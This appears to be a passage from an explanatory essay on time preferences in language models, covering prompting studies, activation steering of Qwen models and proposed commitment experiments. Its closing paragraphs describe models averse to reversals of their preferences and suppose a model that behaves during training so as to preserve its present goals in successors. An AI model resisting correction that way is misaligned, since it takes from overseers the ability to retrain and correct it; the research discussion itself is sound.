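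An assistant needs to follow its users' time preferences more than it needs its own. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented, gave them a list of eight choices between small sums at different dates, and asked for the number of the first choice in which they would wait. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, both of which reason before answering, reliably became more patient when told to be future-oriented and less patient when told to be present-oriented. Some models, including GPT-4o, moved in the wrong direction.

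DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini were also more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient when told to imagine a national disaster. Grok-3 and Google's Gemma gave the same answer in every trial. The format may explain some of the failures, because a model that misread the list would seem to ignore the instruction. Even so, someone asking one of these models for pension advice cannot assume that telling it to think about the long term will change its advice.

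### Steering patience from inside the model

Researchers can also alter a model's choices without changing its instructions. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In activation steering, researchers record the activations for two contrasting sets of answers, subtract one set's average from the other's, and add a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it answers a new question.

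Rios-Sialer and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 toward long-term or short-term answers. At the best layer and strength, steering toward the long term multiplied the odds of a long-term over a short-term answer by about 3.4. Steering in the opposite direction made short-term answers more likely. At a slightly higher strength, the model's writing got worse. They also found that the model's activations represented deadlines in order, from seconds to centuries, although the model made little use of this information in its choices.

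Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, obtained larger effects in Qwen3-32B with its reasoning switched off. They derived the steering direction from 400 questions, each with a short-term and a long-term answer. One question about a project contrasted what the team could deliver in 30 days with the position it wanted in ten years. They then tested the direction by asking the model whether a user should take one sum of money now or another after a delay of between an hour and ten years.

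| Steering of Qwen3-32B | Later sum needed, as a multiple of the immediate sum (average over all delays) |
|---|---|
| Toward the short term | 8.34 |
| None | 2.67 |
| Toward the long term | 1.12 |

The effect was greatest at long delays. With strong steering toward the short term, the model advised taking $100 now over $10,000 in ten years. With equally strong steering toward the long term, it advised waiting ten years for less than $180, a return of at most 6% a year. Adding a random direction of the same size had much smaller effects, which did not consistently follow the sign of the steering.

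It is less certain that the direction represents time preference alone. Mráz and Shenk point out that long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and less urgent, so steering may change the general style of the answers. They also did not compare steering with telling the model to think further ahead. A change in any discount rate, constant or falling, would have the most effect at long delays, so the results do not show whether steering brought the model closer to a constant rate. Steering changed how patient the model was, which, as with the schoolchildren's training, is different from making it consistent.

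In these experiments, the researchers chose the direction and applied it. This is a much blunter change than the rewrite Miller and Yampolskiy imagined, in which an agent fixes its own weights by date.

### Plans, commitments and later versions

None of these studies had a model make a plan, moved the date forward and then offered the choice again. Predicting a broken plan from answers given at one moment requires assuming time invariance, meaning that the same delays lead to the same choices whatever the date. Halevy's experiment cast doubt on this assumption for people, but it is safer for a model with fixed parameters and no memory of earlier conversations. Asking such a model about payments in 30 and 37 days, and separately about payments today and in a week, is close to asking it about the same two payments on dates 30 days apart.

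*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) compared near and distant choices in this way, as part of a test of 20 models for 30 biases. The models answered the two versions independently. The study found each of the 30 biases in at least some of the models, but all of the models tested are now old. Tak and colleagues included two-week waits that began immediately, in two weeks and in four weeks. Their analysis pooled waits of the same length, so it does not show whether the models were more impatient when the wait began immediately.

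An agent that works for weeks and keeps notes can read its earlier plan. It might follow the plan only because it is in the notes, while a copy without them would take the smaller, earlier reward. An experimenter could test this by running both versions through the same simulated month. If only the agent with notes waited for the larger reward, the notes would be working like one of Ainslie's personal rules, leaving the agent's discounting unchanged.

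None of the studies offered a model a way to bind itself. An experimenter could give an agent a simulated budget and let it pay to remove a smaller reward before that reward became available. The amount it paid would be better evidence than a fitted curve of whether it foresaw a change of mind. The experimenter would also have to offer bindings that forced the agent to take the smaller reward, because a model that often picks the first option on a list would buy some of both kinds, as many of the gym members did when they accepted contracts to exercise more and contracts to exercise less.

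It is also unknown whether a model would choose to change its own discounting. Mazeika and colleagues studied a related question by describing futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. More capable models tended to be more averse to reversals of their strong preferences. An agent with this attitude and a sliding discount function would have a reason to fix the weight it gives each date, since its ranking of dated rewards would otherwise reverse as time passed. But the test used outcomes such as gifts and political events, not rewards at different dates, and the models only compared descriptions.

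During training, a model might also behave in ways it expects will preserve its present goals in its successors. This would resemble precommitment, because an earlier agent would be acting to influence what a later one does. But the model would be trying to preserve its goals, not to change how its successors discount the future.
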